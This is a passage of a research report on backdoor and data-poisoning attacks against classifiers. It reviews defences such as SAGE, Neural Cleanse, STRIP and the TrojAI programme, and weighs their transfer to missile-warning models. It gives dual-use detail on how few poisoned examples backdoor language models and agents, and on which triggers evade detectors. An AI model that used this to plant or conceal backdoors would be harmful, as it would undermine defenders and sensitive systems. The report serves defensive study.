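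Liezenga and colleagues complain that the lack of large, representative military data sets prevents a proper assessment of either the attack or the defence. They had to assemble their own data set from public images, which mostly show large vehicles from the ground, although aerial views would often be more useful. They also ask for images with real patches in the scene, because they had added theirs by editing the images.

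### Starting from a few known examples

A defender who has already found one or two poisoned examples can look for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, do this with only 22 verified images from a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Two are poisoned, and the other 20 are clean, with two from each class. This is too few to train a classifier on, so they train a network on a different set of photographs to place similar images close together, and then leave it fixed. For every unverified image $i$, SAGE calculates

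$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The result is a weighted vote, and SAGE removes the image if at least half of the weight comes from poisoned examples.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks. Three had no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph. Against these three, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. The other four were backdoors that altered 1% of the training set. Three of those backdoors, the Wicked variants, select which images to poison instead of taking them at random.

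| Backdoor attack | Attack success: no defence | Activation clustering | SAGE | Clean accuracy: no defence | Activation clustering | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 90.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 94.0% |

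Activation clustering worked very well on one attack and had almost no effect on the other three. SAGE weakened all four, but at least one trigger still worked 46% of the time.

The two verified poisoned images may be the hardest input to obtain. If 1% of the data is poisoned, an inspector who picks images at random has to examine about 200 to come across two, and then has to recognise them. Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which professional annotators missed over 86% of such alterations. They assume slower, error-free forensic work, and do not test what happens if a poisoned image ends up among the verified clean ones.

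The verified clean images also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. They tested only photographs and say other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation. For radar or radio, the defender would also need a network that places similar signals together, trained on data the attacker had not tampered with.

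### What a flag is worth when poisoning is rare

Against the three attacks without a trigger, 35% to 51% of the images that SAGE removed were clean. SAGE flagged only about 1% or fewer of the clean images, but there were 99 clean images for every poisoned one, so even this small error rate produced hundreds of false alarms.

The effect grows quickly as poisoning becomes rarer. Suppose that an organisation has 100,000 radar recordings and a detector that catches 95% of poisoned examples while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. If 100 recordings are poisoned, the detector flags 95 of them, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 clean recordings. Only one flagged recording in 54 is poisoned. In general, if $r$ is the poisoning rate, $d$ the share of poisoned examples that the detector catches and $a$ the share of clean ones that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

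$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)a}$$

The table applies this to the invented detector, and to a better one that flags only 0.5% of clean recordings.

| Poisoned recordings | Wrongly flagged share of clean data | Poisoned recordings flagged | Clean recordings flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 5% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 67.9% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16.1% |
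| 100 (0.1%) | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 0.5% | 95 | about 500 | 16.0% |
| None | 5% | 0 | 5,000 | 0% |

The bottom row matters most to an organisation that has not been attacked, which would still have 5,000 suspicious recordings to explain. Deleting them all may be tolerable when data are plentiful. But a detector of unusual examples will tend to pick out rare vehicles and odd viewing angles, and losing those would harm a radar recogniser most.

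Published tests can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. In the AutoDetect evaluation, every image appeared once with a patch and once without, so half of the data were poisoned. AutoDetect classified 95% of the images correctly on one public data set, but that accuracy would be impressive in practice only if poisoning were about as common as it was in the test.

### Reconstructing the trigger from a finished model

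A buyer who never sees the training data can still ask how easily inputs can be pushed into each class. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed in 2019 to answer this by searching for the trigger itself. The defender takes a collection of clean inputs and, for one candidate class $t$, looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that says where to apply it:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

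The first term rewards a pattern that sends every input to class $t$. The second penalises a large mask, so the search finds the smallest pattern that works. The defender repeats the search for every class. Making a clean model assign any input to a given class usually takes a substantial change to the input, but a much smaller change is enough for a backdoored model's target class, because the model has learned to associate the trigger with that class.

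To decide whether a mask is unusually small, the defender measures its distance from the median mask size and divides that by the typical distance (1.4826 times the median distance). The defender flags the mask if the result is above 2. Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 9, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median size is 100 and the median distance is 10, so the smallest mask scores $91/14.8$, or about 6.1.

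This comparison cannot work for a model with only two classes, which includes any yes-or-no detector. The median lies midway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it and the score is always 0.67, even if one mask covers two pixels and the other covers 2,000. A defender could compare the two sizes directly but would have no other classes to show what size is normal.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed pattern that works on inputs from every class. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observe that such methods miss triggers that change an image's overall style. The phase rotation used against modulation classifiers in 2019 is similar, since it alters every sample and no small mask can reproduce it. Neural Cleanse can also miss a backdoor that affects only one source class, because it searches for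 a pattern that works on every class. Zhu, Ning and colleagues note that an attack on a few chosen inputs may need no trigger, which leaves nothing to reconstruct.

### Reading a model's reliance on each pixel

Another kind of model, the tensor network, is much easier to inspect. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (Scharf, Trenti and colleagues, 2026) classified MSTAR vehicles with a tensor network that stores one enormous table of weights as a tree of small connected tables. The mathematics comes from quantum physics, but the model runs on an ordinary computer. The experiment used eight vehicle classes, with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and split at random into training and test sets. The model trained on unaltered images scored 99.05%.

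They then altered the data in two ways, leaving every label correct. In one test, they replaced a single background pixel in every image with a value that encoded the vehicle's class, from 0.8 for one class down to 0.1 for another, with a little noise. The model scored 99.3% on test images altered in the same way but 92.68% on clean ones. In the other, they multiplied the background by a faint, speckle-like pattern that was the same for all images of a class. That model scored 99.86% on altered images and 82.18% on clean ones. A user whose test images came from the same poisoned source would therefore have seen a slightly higher score than from the model trained on unaltered data.

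Scharf and colleagues exposed the problem by calculating an entropy for every pixel from the weights alone. The calculation divides the model into one pixel and everything else, including the other pixels and the class label. A standard decomposition then writes the weights as a sum of terms, each pairing a part for the pixel with a part for the rest. If $\alpha_i$ is the strength of term $i$, scaled so that the squares add up to 1, the entropy is

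$$H=-\sum_i \alpha_i^2\log\alpha_i^2$$

If there is only one term, $H$ is zero, and the pixel can only multiply all the class scores by the same number, which doesn't help identify the correct class. Each pixel in this model can have at most two terms, and $H$ reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when they are equally strong. A high value means the model's answer depends on how that pixel combines with the rest of the image.

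In the clean model, the entropies were high in the centre, where the vehicle is, and low around it. After the first alteration, the changed pixel had by far the highest entropy in the image. After the second, high values spread across the background. Finding these differences did not require any images.

The tensor networks readily learned the false clues and lost accuracy as a result, although the paper presents these results as evidence that they are robust to poisoning. The results instead support the claim that a person can inspect these models. Even so, the test was easy, because the alteration was in every training image and in a place that a reader knows should not affect the classification. A backdoor trigger might appear in 1% of the images and sit on the vehicle, where the pixels already matter to the classification. Scharf and colleagues did not plant a backdoor with a target class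 or measure an attack success rate, so it is unknown how the entropies would look in that case.

### Seven years of TrojAI

The largest effort to detect backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) is the final report. Test teams trained large collections of clean and backdoored models. Competing research teams then submitted software to tell the two apart, which was tested on models that NIST kept on its own computers and the competing teams had never seen.

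Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis calculates statistics from a model's parameters and compares them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast, but it works best on small models and needs those reference models. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, is slower but was arguably more successful. The table gives the best trigger-inversion results in the final report.

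| Task of the models | Date of test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 to February 2021 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Processing text | March 2021 to January 2022 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Detecting objects in images | August 2022 and February 2023 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Classifying images | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Recognising malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Recognising botnet traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
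| Generating text | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The botnet test is the most relevant to sensor signals, because its inputs were neither photographs nor text. Each model read the first 784 bytes of a network connection as if they were a 28-by-28-pixel image. The test team poisoned the models with correctly labelled examples and restricted the trigger to bytes that could change without making the traffic invalid. An AUC of 0.71 means the detector ranked a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one in 29% of comparisons. One test cannot show whether the data, the correct labels or the restricted trigger made detection hard.

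Detectors also generalized poorly between tests. They were sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training, and some that did well on one collection of image classifiers did badly on another. The report covers images, text, game-playing agents and cybersecurity, but not radar or radio. A radar developer who wanted to use weight analysis would probably first have to train a collection of clean and backdoored radar models, and guess what the attacker's trigger looked like.

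The programme mostly used backdoors that worked very reliably. Kristopher Reese, who managed it, estimated in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that attacks on some of the test models succeeded 90–95% of the time. Physical triggers, such as the metal plate in front of a gesture radar, succeed less often, so detecting weaker backdoors matters too. On models that answer questions about a text, detectors did almost as well against weak backdoors as against strong ones, typically losing less than 0.05 in AUC. On text-generating models, four detectors had perfect scores against strong backdoors, but at least one did little better than guessing against weak ones. This comparison used only 12 weakly backdoored models.

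Detectors also flagged clean models. Networks learn shortcuts from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass, and these can behave much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call them natural Trojans. SAR recognisers that rely on background clutter may well have the same problem, and flagging one might reveal a flaw worth fixing even if no attacker was involved.

Defenders may not be able to remove a backdoor safely even after they find it. TrojAI's teams made many triggers less effective through retraining and other repairs, but the TrojAI report concludes that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

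### Checking inputs as they arrive

An operator who has to use a model of uncertain origin can look for the trigger in each new input. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, start from the idea that a backdoored network ignores nearly everything except the trigger. The defender makes $N$ copies of an incoming image, superimposes a different clean image on each and runs all the copies through the model. If $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for copy $n$, the average entropy is

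$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_c p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

For a clean input, the model's predictions on the mixtures are uncertain, so the entropy $H$ is high. With ten classes, $H$ is 3.3 bits if the model gives every class equal probability. If the input contains a trigger that survives the mixing, the model still gives the target class a high probability, and $H$ is low. When that probability is 99% for every mixture, $H$ is only about 0.1 bits. The defender sets a threshold beforehand by testing clean inputs, then rejects any input whose $H$ falls below it.

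STRIP fails if mixing inputs damages the trigger or if the trigger works only with particular content. For example, a backdoor that changes tanks into lorries but leaves other vehicles alone may stop working once another image covers the tank. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes a faint trigger for which STRIP gave nearly the same entropies with and without it, although that comparison used only 20 images. A phase-rotation trigger would probably escape detection too, because adding an unrotated signal to a rotated one gives a mixture with no single rotation, so the model may no longer recognise the trigger.

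TrojAI's researchers tried replacing STRIP's fixed rule with a network that learns what triggered inputs look like inside a model. They trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. It was right about 81% of the time with one clean image for comparison and 90% with 300.

Even a low error rate adds up in a system that runs all day. A check that wrongly rejects 1% of clean inputs would reject 100 of every 10,000, and each time the operator would have to decide, without the model's answer, whether to trust the sensor.

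## What is publicly known about launch-detection and track-classification models?

None of the backdoor experiments described so far used data from a missile-warning sensor. To judge how they apply to warning systems, we need to know roughly what a warning model would receive and what it would decide. Governments keep most of this secret, but public documents describe the sensors in general terms, the steps from a detection to a warning, and some of the software.

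### What the sensors measure

The first sign of a launch is usually heat from the rocket's exhaust, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. The United States launched its first Defense Support Program satellite for this purpose in 1970 and retired the last two in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) satellites do the same job.

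The retired satellites also detected other hot or bright sources, such as forest fires and volcanic eruptions. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, adds aurora, solar glare and interference. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the instruction at length and warns that a later version may have replaced it.

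Changes over time help separate these sources. A fire stays in one place for hours and a glint of sunlight may last seconds, while a missile's plume moves steadily and vanishes within minutes when the engines stop. A launch-detection model would therefore probably take a sequence of infrared measurements, not a single picture. One satellite gives only the plume's direction, but two satellites looking from different angles can locate it in three dimensions, which the instruction calls stereo coverage.

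Ground radars can follow the missile after its engines stop. Each echo gives the missile's distance, direction and speed towards or away from the radar. After correcting for distance, software can also use the echo's strength to estimate how large the object appears to the radar. This apparent size rises and falls as the object turns. The US Upgraded Early Warning Radars track long-range missiles and satellites in this way, according to Sodders's official Space Force article, *Sense, Make Sense, Win*.

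Radar information arrives later because the Earth blocks the view. A radar on the ground can see a missile at a height of 100 kilometres only if it is within about 1,100 kilometres. If the missile is at 1,000 kilometres, the limit is about 3,400 kilometres. These figures ignore the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere.

### Detecting, tracking and classifying

Launch detection means deciding whether a missile has taken off. Tracking joins separate detections of one object into a path, and classification assigns that object to a type. Errors can occur separately at each step.

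Suppose that a radar observes an object every ten seconds. At 7 kilometres per second, the object moves 70 kilometres between observations, so the tracking software has to predict where it will appear next. The software then corrects its prediction using the new measurement:

$$\hat x_{\text{new}}=\hat x_{\text{pred}}+K\,(z-\hat x_{\text{pred}})$$

Here $z$ is the measurement and $K$ is a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher when the measurement is more reliable. If the predicted distance is 1,000 kilometres, the measured distance is 1,001 kilometres and $K=0.3$, the new estimate is 1,000.3 kilometres. If two objects fly close together, the software may attach a detection to the wrong track. A classifier would then receive a history that mixes the two objects.

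Some classification needs no machine learning. Above the atmosphere, an object with its engines off follows an ellipse, and its current motion determines how close that ellipse comes to the Earth's centre:

$$\frac1a=\frac2r-\frac{v^2}{\mu},\qquad r_{\min}=a\left(1-\sqrt{1-\frac{r^2v^2\cos^2\gamma}{\mu a}}\right)$$

The object's distance from the Earth's centre is $r$, its speed is $v$, its angle of climb is $\gamma$, and $\mu$ is a constant for the Earth's gravity. An object 200 kilometres up, moving at 6.7 kilometres per second and climbing at 25 degrees, has an $r_{\min}$ of about 2,700 kilometres. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so the object must come down. A satellite in a circular orbit at the same height moves at 7.8 kilometres per second and stays up.

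Distinguishing a warhead from a decoy is much harder, because gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally in space. Their paths may be almost the same until they re-enter the atmosphere. Before re-entry, a classifier needs other clues, such as echo strength, a range profile or micro-Doppler.

The usefulness of micro-Doppler depends on the radar's wavelength. Suppose a warhead wobbles once a second, moving one part of its surface 5 centimetres either side of its average position. The part's peak speed towards the radar is 0.31 metres per second. The Doppler shift is $2v/\lambda$, where $v$ is the speed and $\lambda$ is the wavelength, so it peaks at about 21 hertz for a 3-centimetre wavelength but only 0.9 hertz for a 70-centimetre one.

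Strategic Command's instruction divides the work differently, into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out an event from the background. Discrimination means deciding whether the event threatens US interests, although radar engineers often use the word for separating warheads from decoys. Notification means sending the result to command centres. According to the instruction, operators can adjust how often each step produces anomalous reports but cannot eliminate them.

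### Where machine learning appears in the public record

The clearest public evidence about fielded software concerns FORGE, the new American ground system for processing data from missile-warning satellites. According to Space Operations Command, the 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted a version with new data-processing software for operational use on 23 September 2025. Space Systems Command, which is acquiring the system, describes improved sensor processing, extended tracking and faster threat detection. The article by Sodders reports plans for FORGE to support the squadron that provides round-the-clock warning by early 2027. Neither that article nor the Space Systems Command announcement mentions machine learning.

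If a press release doesn't mention learned models, that is only weak evidence that the software has none. The software may contain learned models that officials had no reason to mention, or it may rely entirely on fixed rules and physics.

Other sources state that AI is already in use but give few details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo, reports that early-warning sensors already use "simpler forms of AI", without naming a sensor or a type of model. The memo lists backdoors from poisoned training data among the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) states that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. Both descriptions of existing AI could apply to software that follows rules written by programmers,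 which has no training data to poison.

China may have gone further. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) lists radars and early-warning platforms among the equipment into which China has integrated AI for decision-making and situational awareness. The claim is about deployed equipment, but it does not establish that a learned model classifies targets, because AI in a radar could instead schedule its beams or organise an operator's display.

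Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, consider it highly likely that the US has begun integrating advanced AI into its nuclear command systems. They expect warning systems to use it to combine data from several sensors, reduce false alarms and distinguish warheads from decoys, but they present this as an assumption based on official priorities. Their examples of work under way are tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's language models with US nuclear agencies and laboratories, which provide little information about sensor classifiers.

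In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked industry for AI software to combine radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports on space and missile threats, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The software should display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably two. It should also attach a confidence score to each alert and support both human analysts and automated processes. According to the request, existing tools have difficulty distinguishing objects that are close together.

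The same unit had asked in February for low-cost sensors that can track missiles and tell real threats from decoys. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that the unit plans to demonstrate them in orbit within two years. These plans for prototypes are not evidence that a working classifier exists.

None of these sources shows a learned classifier making the warning decision, but US policy does not clearly rule one out. The Federation of American Scientists cites a policy statement in the defence law for the 2025 fiscal year, under which AI must not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That requirement applies after the president has decided, and a model that labelled an infrared plume or a radar track would operate much earlier.

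### Open research on similar classifiers

Researchers have published classifiers for missiles themselves. In their work on aircraft, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) cite a 2019 algorithm by Persico, Ilioudis, Clemente and Soraghan that classifies ballistic targets using high-resolution range profiles. Three studies of aircraft show in more detail how range-profile classifiers work and how much they depend on simulation.

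Chen, Sun and colleagues simulated profiles of three fighter aircraft, each with 501 range cells. Their network treats the cells as a graph, a set of points joined by links. If cells $i$ and $j$ have echo strengths $h_i$ and $h_j$, the strength of their link is

$$e_{ij}=\frac{h_i h_j}{|i-j|+1}$$

Two cells with strengths of 4 and 3 have a link of 6 if they are neighbours, but 2 if they are five cells apart. The network can therefore use the arrangement of strong reflectors as well as their individual strengths.

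This network was right 91.6% of the time with 900 training profiles per aircraft. Linear discriminant analysis, a much simpler statistical method, reached 90.5%, so a neural network may not have been necessary for this test. The gap was larger with 300 profiles per aircraft, where the network reached 90.8% and linear discriminant analysis reached 84.0%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, studied radar range profiles distorted by a jammer that records parts of a radar's pulse and sends them back. They trained one network on simulated military aircraft and tested the same design separately on measured profiles of five types of airliner. On the measured profiles, accuracy was 97.3% for jamming settings that appeared in training and 89.0% for new ones. They divided the profiles at random by viewing angle, so many test profiles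 probably had close neighbours in the training set, and a test on separate flights could be harder.

*Few-shot Radar High-resolution Range Profile* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined simulated and measured data for the Yak-42, An-26 and Cessna Citation, with at most ten measured training profiles of each.

| Study | Objects | Model | Training profiles | Simulated share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
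| Chen and colleagues (2024) | 3 fighters | Graph network | 2,700 | 100% | 91.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, simulated test | 6 military aircraft | Convolutional network with attention | About 18,200 for each jamming setting | 100% | 97.2% |
| Same study, measured test | 5 airliners | Same design | About 4,500 for each jamming setting | None, apart from any added jamming | 97.3% |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 3 aircraft | Network that aligns simulated and measured features | 162,030 | 99.98% | 90.2% |

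These accuracies come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They are also poor estimates of how well a radar could recognise a warhead, because a smaller object gives a classifier much less structure to work with. The 2026 study used a bandwidth of 400 MHz, which gives range cells 37.5 centimetres long. Seen end-on, the 36-metre Yak-42 covers about 97 cells, while an object two metres long would cover about five.

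The studies also do not show how well models can separate plumes from clutter or classify objects by their motion, because those tasks use very different inputs from the ones studied. A plume classifier would work mainly from brightness over time, and a track classifier from a sequence of positions, speeds and echo strengths.

### Why real examples are scarce

An air force can't arrange flights of an adversary's missiles to collect radar data, as it can with its own aircraft. Chen, Yu and colleagues describe this problem for uncooperative targets in general. The target's fast manoeuvres and the radar's settings make it difficult to collect profiles from every angle in advance, but a computer model of the target can supply them all.

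Simulated profiles differ from real ones, however. The researchers first correct the average and spread of the simulated profiles to match the few measured profiles from similar angles. In simplified form, the correction is

$$x'=\mu_m+\frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_s}\,(x-\mu_s)$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the simulated values, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are those of the measured ones. If simulated values average 10 with a spread of 2, and measured values average 12 with a spread of 3, a simulated value of 14 becomes 18. The researchers then train the network to give simulated and measured profiles of the same aircraft similar internal features.

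Trained on only ten measured profiles per aircraft, an ordinary convolutional network was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The full method, which also used simulated data, reached 90.2%, and 74.9% with a single measured profile per aircraft. Much of the gain came from the simple correction, which by itself raised an older method's accuracy from 78.7% to 86.4%. Accuracy fell to 71.9% when the measured profiles were noisier, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels instead of 30.

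Data is also scarce for new sensors, because recordings from an older satellite may not match what a new one records. In April 2024, the US Space Development Agency's first tracking satellites were collecting data, but none had yet been in the right place during a missile launch, according to Albon (2024), in *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test*.

The US military sees real launches often, though. Hayes, citing a 2025 video, says crews at a US warning base typically see between six and 20 missiles in a quiet shift. Even with only one such shift a day, they would see more than 2,000 a year, and hundreds of missiles may fly in a single day of war. The US military therefore probably has a large archive of data on real plumes from common missiles. It would have far fewer examples of new missile types, and none of a large nuclear attack. Outside researchers can't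 normally use such an archive, which helps to explain why they study airliners.

### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor and by people

The United States checks a possible attack with two sensors that rely on different physical effects, normally infrared and radar. Strategic Command's instruction calls this "dual phenomenology". It differs from stereo coverage, in which both sensors are infrared. Sodders quotes a FORGE official who describes matching a SBIRS detection with information from ground radar.

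If the two sensors make mistakes independently, requiring both to agree greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose that in some period, the infrared system has a one-in-1,000 chance of falsely reporting a launch and the radar has a one-in-500 chance of falsely reporting a matching track. The chance of both is then one in 500,000. The calculation fails if the same fault affects both reports, such as a fault in software that processes data from both sensors.

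Agreement between infrared and radar sensors also does not establish what an object is for. If a country launches a satellite, both will correctly detect a rocket. Somebody still has to decide whether the rocket is a threat, and that decision may depend on its path, advance notice of the launch or intelligence.

People make that assessment under the procedures Hayes describes. For regional missile attacks, operators report a launch by voice on a conference call, and the Missile Warning Center determines whether the data are real or false and what kind of event occurred. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian defence command, assesses attacks on North America. These people provide only a partly independent check because they rely on many of the same sensors and displays.

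In peacetime, a separate safeguard requires an operator in the regional warning system to take two actions before releasing a missile report. This prevents accidental releases but does not provide a second opinion, because one person can take both actions. During a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

The tolerance for error also depends on the mission. Regional commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed because short-range missiles arrive so quickly, while the instruction allows little error in warnings of an attack on the United States. Past experience suggests that people dismiss most ambiguous events. Hayes cites a 1985 study of US warning conferences, the calls in which officers discuss a detected event. Conferences to evaluate possible threats had become about four times as common as in the late 1970s, but only six events led to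 the next stage, a threat assessment conference.

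## How well do the published results transfer to launch-detection and track-classification models?

Four literature searches found no published study that plants a backdoor in a launch-detection or track-classification model, and therefore no attack success rate for either, though classified work may exist. Policy writers have raised the danger without testing it. For example, Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, lists the inherent vulnerabilities of AI systems proposed for nuclear early warning among the nuclear risks of military AI. Judging whether the published results would transfer requires comparing each condition of a warning system with the nearest experiment.

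### Infrared images and tracks

The closest experiment for infrared sensors used a street camera. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) attacked a network that finds cars in thermal images, using an electrically heated sign as the trigger. In the poisoned training images, they either deleted the cars' labels or changed them to "person". The attack succeeded up to 98.21% of the time on edited images. With a real heated sign at a traffic intersection and in a car park, it succeeded up to 98.38% of the time and more than 96% on average. These rates count only cars that the backdoored network could find without the trigger, so ordinary misses do not inflate them.

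The backdoor worked even though a thermal image has a single channel and little texture, which gives an attacker less to work with than a colour photograph. In that respect, the result favours transfer. But at street range the sign covers many pixels. If one pixel of a satellite's sensor covered a square kilometre, an object ten metres square would fill a ten-thousandth of it and contribute little to its total brightness. The car detector also judged single images, whereas a launch-detection model would probably use a sequence.

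Time-series classifiers are among the models most closely related to track classifiers. The attacks by Jiang et al. and Dong et al. change the label of a whole recording, which is close to what a backdoor in a track classifier would do. However, the models they attacked received complete recordings, while a warning system has to classify a track that is still growing.

The other related type of model predicts where road users will go next. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) reports that an attacker could control such a model's predictions by altering 5% of the training data. The trigger combined position and timing, and could even come from a road user with no causal influence on the predicted path. These models take in sequences of positions, as a track classifier does, but they output a path instead of a class.

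A driver can also brake or swerve at any time, but a missile coasting above the atmosphere follows a path set by gravity. Many patterns that a driver could produce on purpose would be impossible in a ballistic track, and ordinary physics software could flag them. The experiments therefore make it plausible that a track classifier could learn a backdoor, but they do not show whether anyone could activate it with a realistic track.

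### The kind of model

None of these results transfers to software that follows written rules, and public sources do not show how much of any warning system is learned from data.

If the model is learned, its size may affect how easily it can be backdoored. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tried to backdoor models that learn to match images with captions. The attack never succeeded on a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million it sometimes worked well and sometimes hardly at all, and at about 30 million it worked every time. Warning models may well be small, since a track contains far less information than a photograph.

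Small size is unlikely to protect a model much, though. The digit classifier in BadNets, a small network, learned its backdoor almost perfectly. Matching millions of images with captions is much harder than telling ten digits apart, so a model of the same size has less capacity to spare for a trigger. A small track classifier with an easy task could behave more like the digit network.

The design of the network matters too, especially for attacks that leave labels correct. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated several published attacks under common conditions. The hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time in a set-up close to the original, but as little as 18% against ResNet-18, a more widely used network. An attacker who cannot learn the design of a secret model should expect this kind of drop in success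 rate.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

A warning model may learn from many simulated examples and few real ones. Adding clean simulations weakens an attack that requires altering a certain share of the training data, but it may not weaken one that requires only a certain number of altered examples.

The clearest evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked in every size of model, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

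Carlini and Terzis found a similar pattern with captioned images, but with a limit. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of language-model agents that operate other software, counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples predicted whether a backdoor was installed, but their share of the training data did not.

| Study | Poisoned examples | Share of the training data | Result |
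|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 0.6% to 0.01% | Equally successful throughout |
| Same study | 75 | Below 0.01% | Weaker with two or three million examples |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | 0.0035% to 0.00016% of the text | Successful at every model size |
| *SilentCall* | Fewer than 750 | Up to 49% | Never installed |
| Same study | 1,000 or more | Varied | Often installed |

Schwarzschild and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about image classifiers. Even when the percentage of poisoned data was fixed, an attack's success could depend strongly on the size of the data set, so they reject that percentage as a way to compare attacks.

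The share still affects whether the backdoor stays hidden, although the number seems to decide whether a model learns the trigger. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves bounds on a poisoned model's errors, which imply that the backdoor fails if the share is too small and that performance on clean data suffers if it is too large. The first implication is consistent with the experiments, because the number and the share rise together in a data set of fixed size. The second fits *SilentCall*, where clean data kept the backdoor dependent on its trigger.

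The thresholds should not be applied directly to radar. The largest vehicle classes in the MSTAR training set described earlier have 299 images each, so 250 altered examples would be nearly a whole class. Yet the federated attack on SAR classifiers probably altered only about 110 images in all. A small classifier with an easy trigger evidently needs fewer altered examples than a language model, and nobody has measured how few a track classifier would need.

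The finding is a problem for data sets that are mostly simulated. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 real recordings are poisoned and the developer adds 99,000 clean simulated ones. The poisoning rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, which makes the poison much harder to find, but the backdoor may be almost as strong as before.

A shortage of real data can also limit an attacker. In the 2026 range-profile study by Chen, Yu and colleagues, someone who could alter only the measured profiles would control at most 30 examples, or 0.02% of the data. Every successful attack in the table used more examples than that. The count may understate the influence of those examples, though, because the method uses the measured profiles to correct the simulated ones. An organisation that runs its own simulation controls nearly all of its data, but an error in the simulation could affect just as much of it.

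### Rare classes

Most published attacks use classes of similar size, while some kinds of event may be very rare in a warning system's data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested how this imbalance affects a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. They made nine of the ten digits rare, added a trigger to as few as 18 images of the rare digits and relabelled those images as the common digit. The attack succeeded more often as the classes became more uneven, whether the researchers held the number or the proportion of altered images constant.

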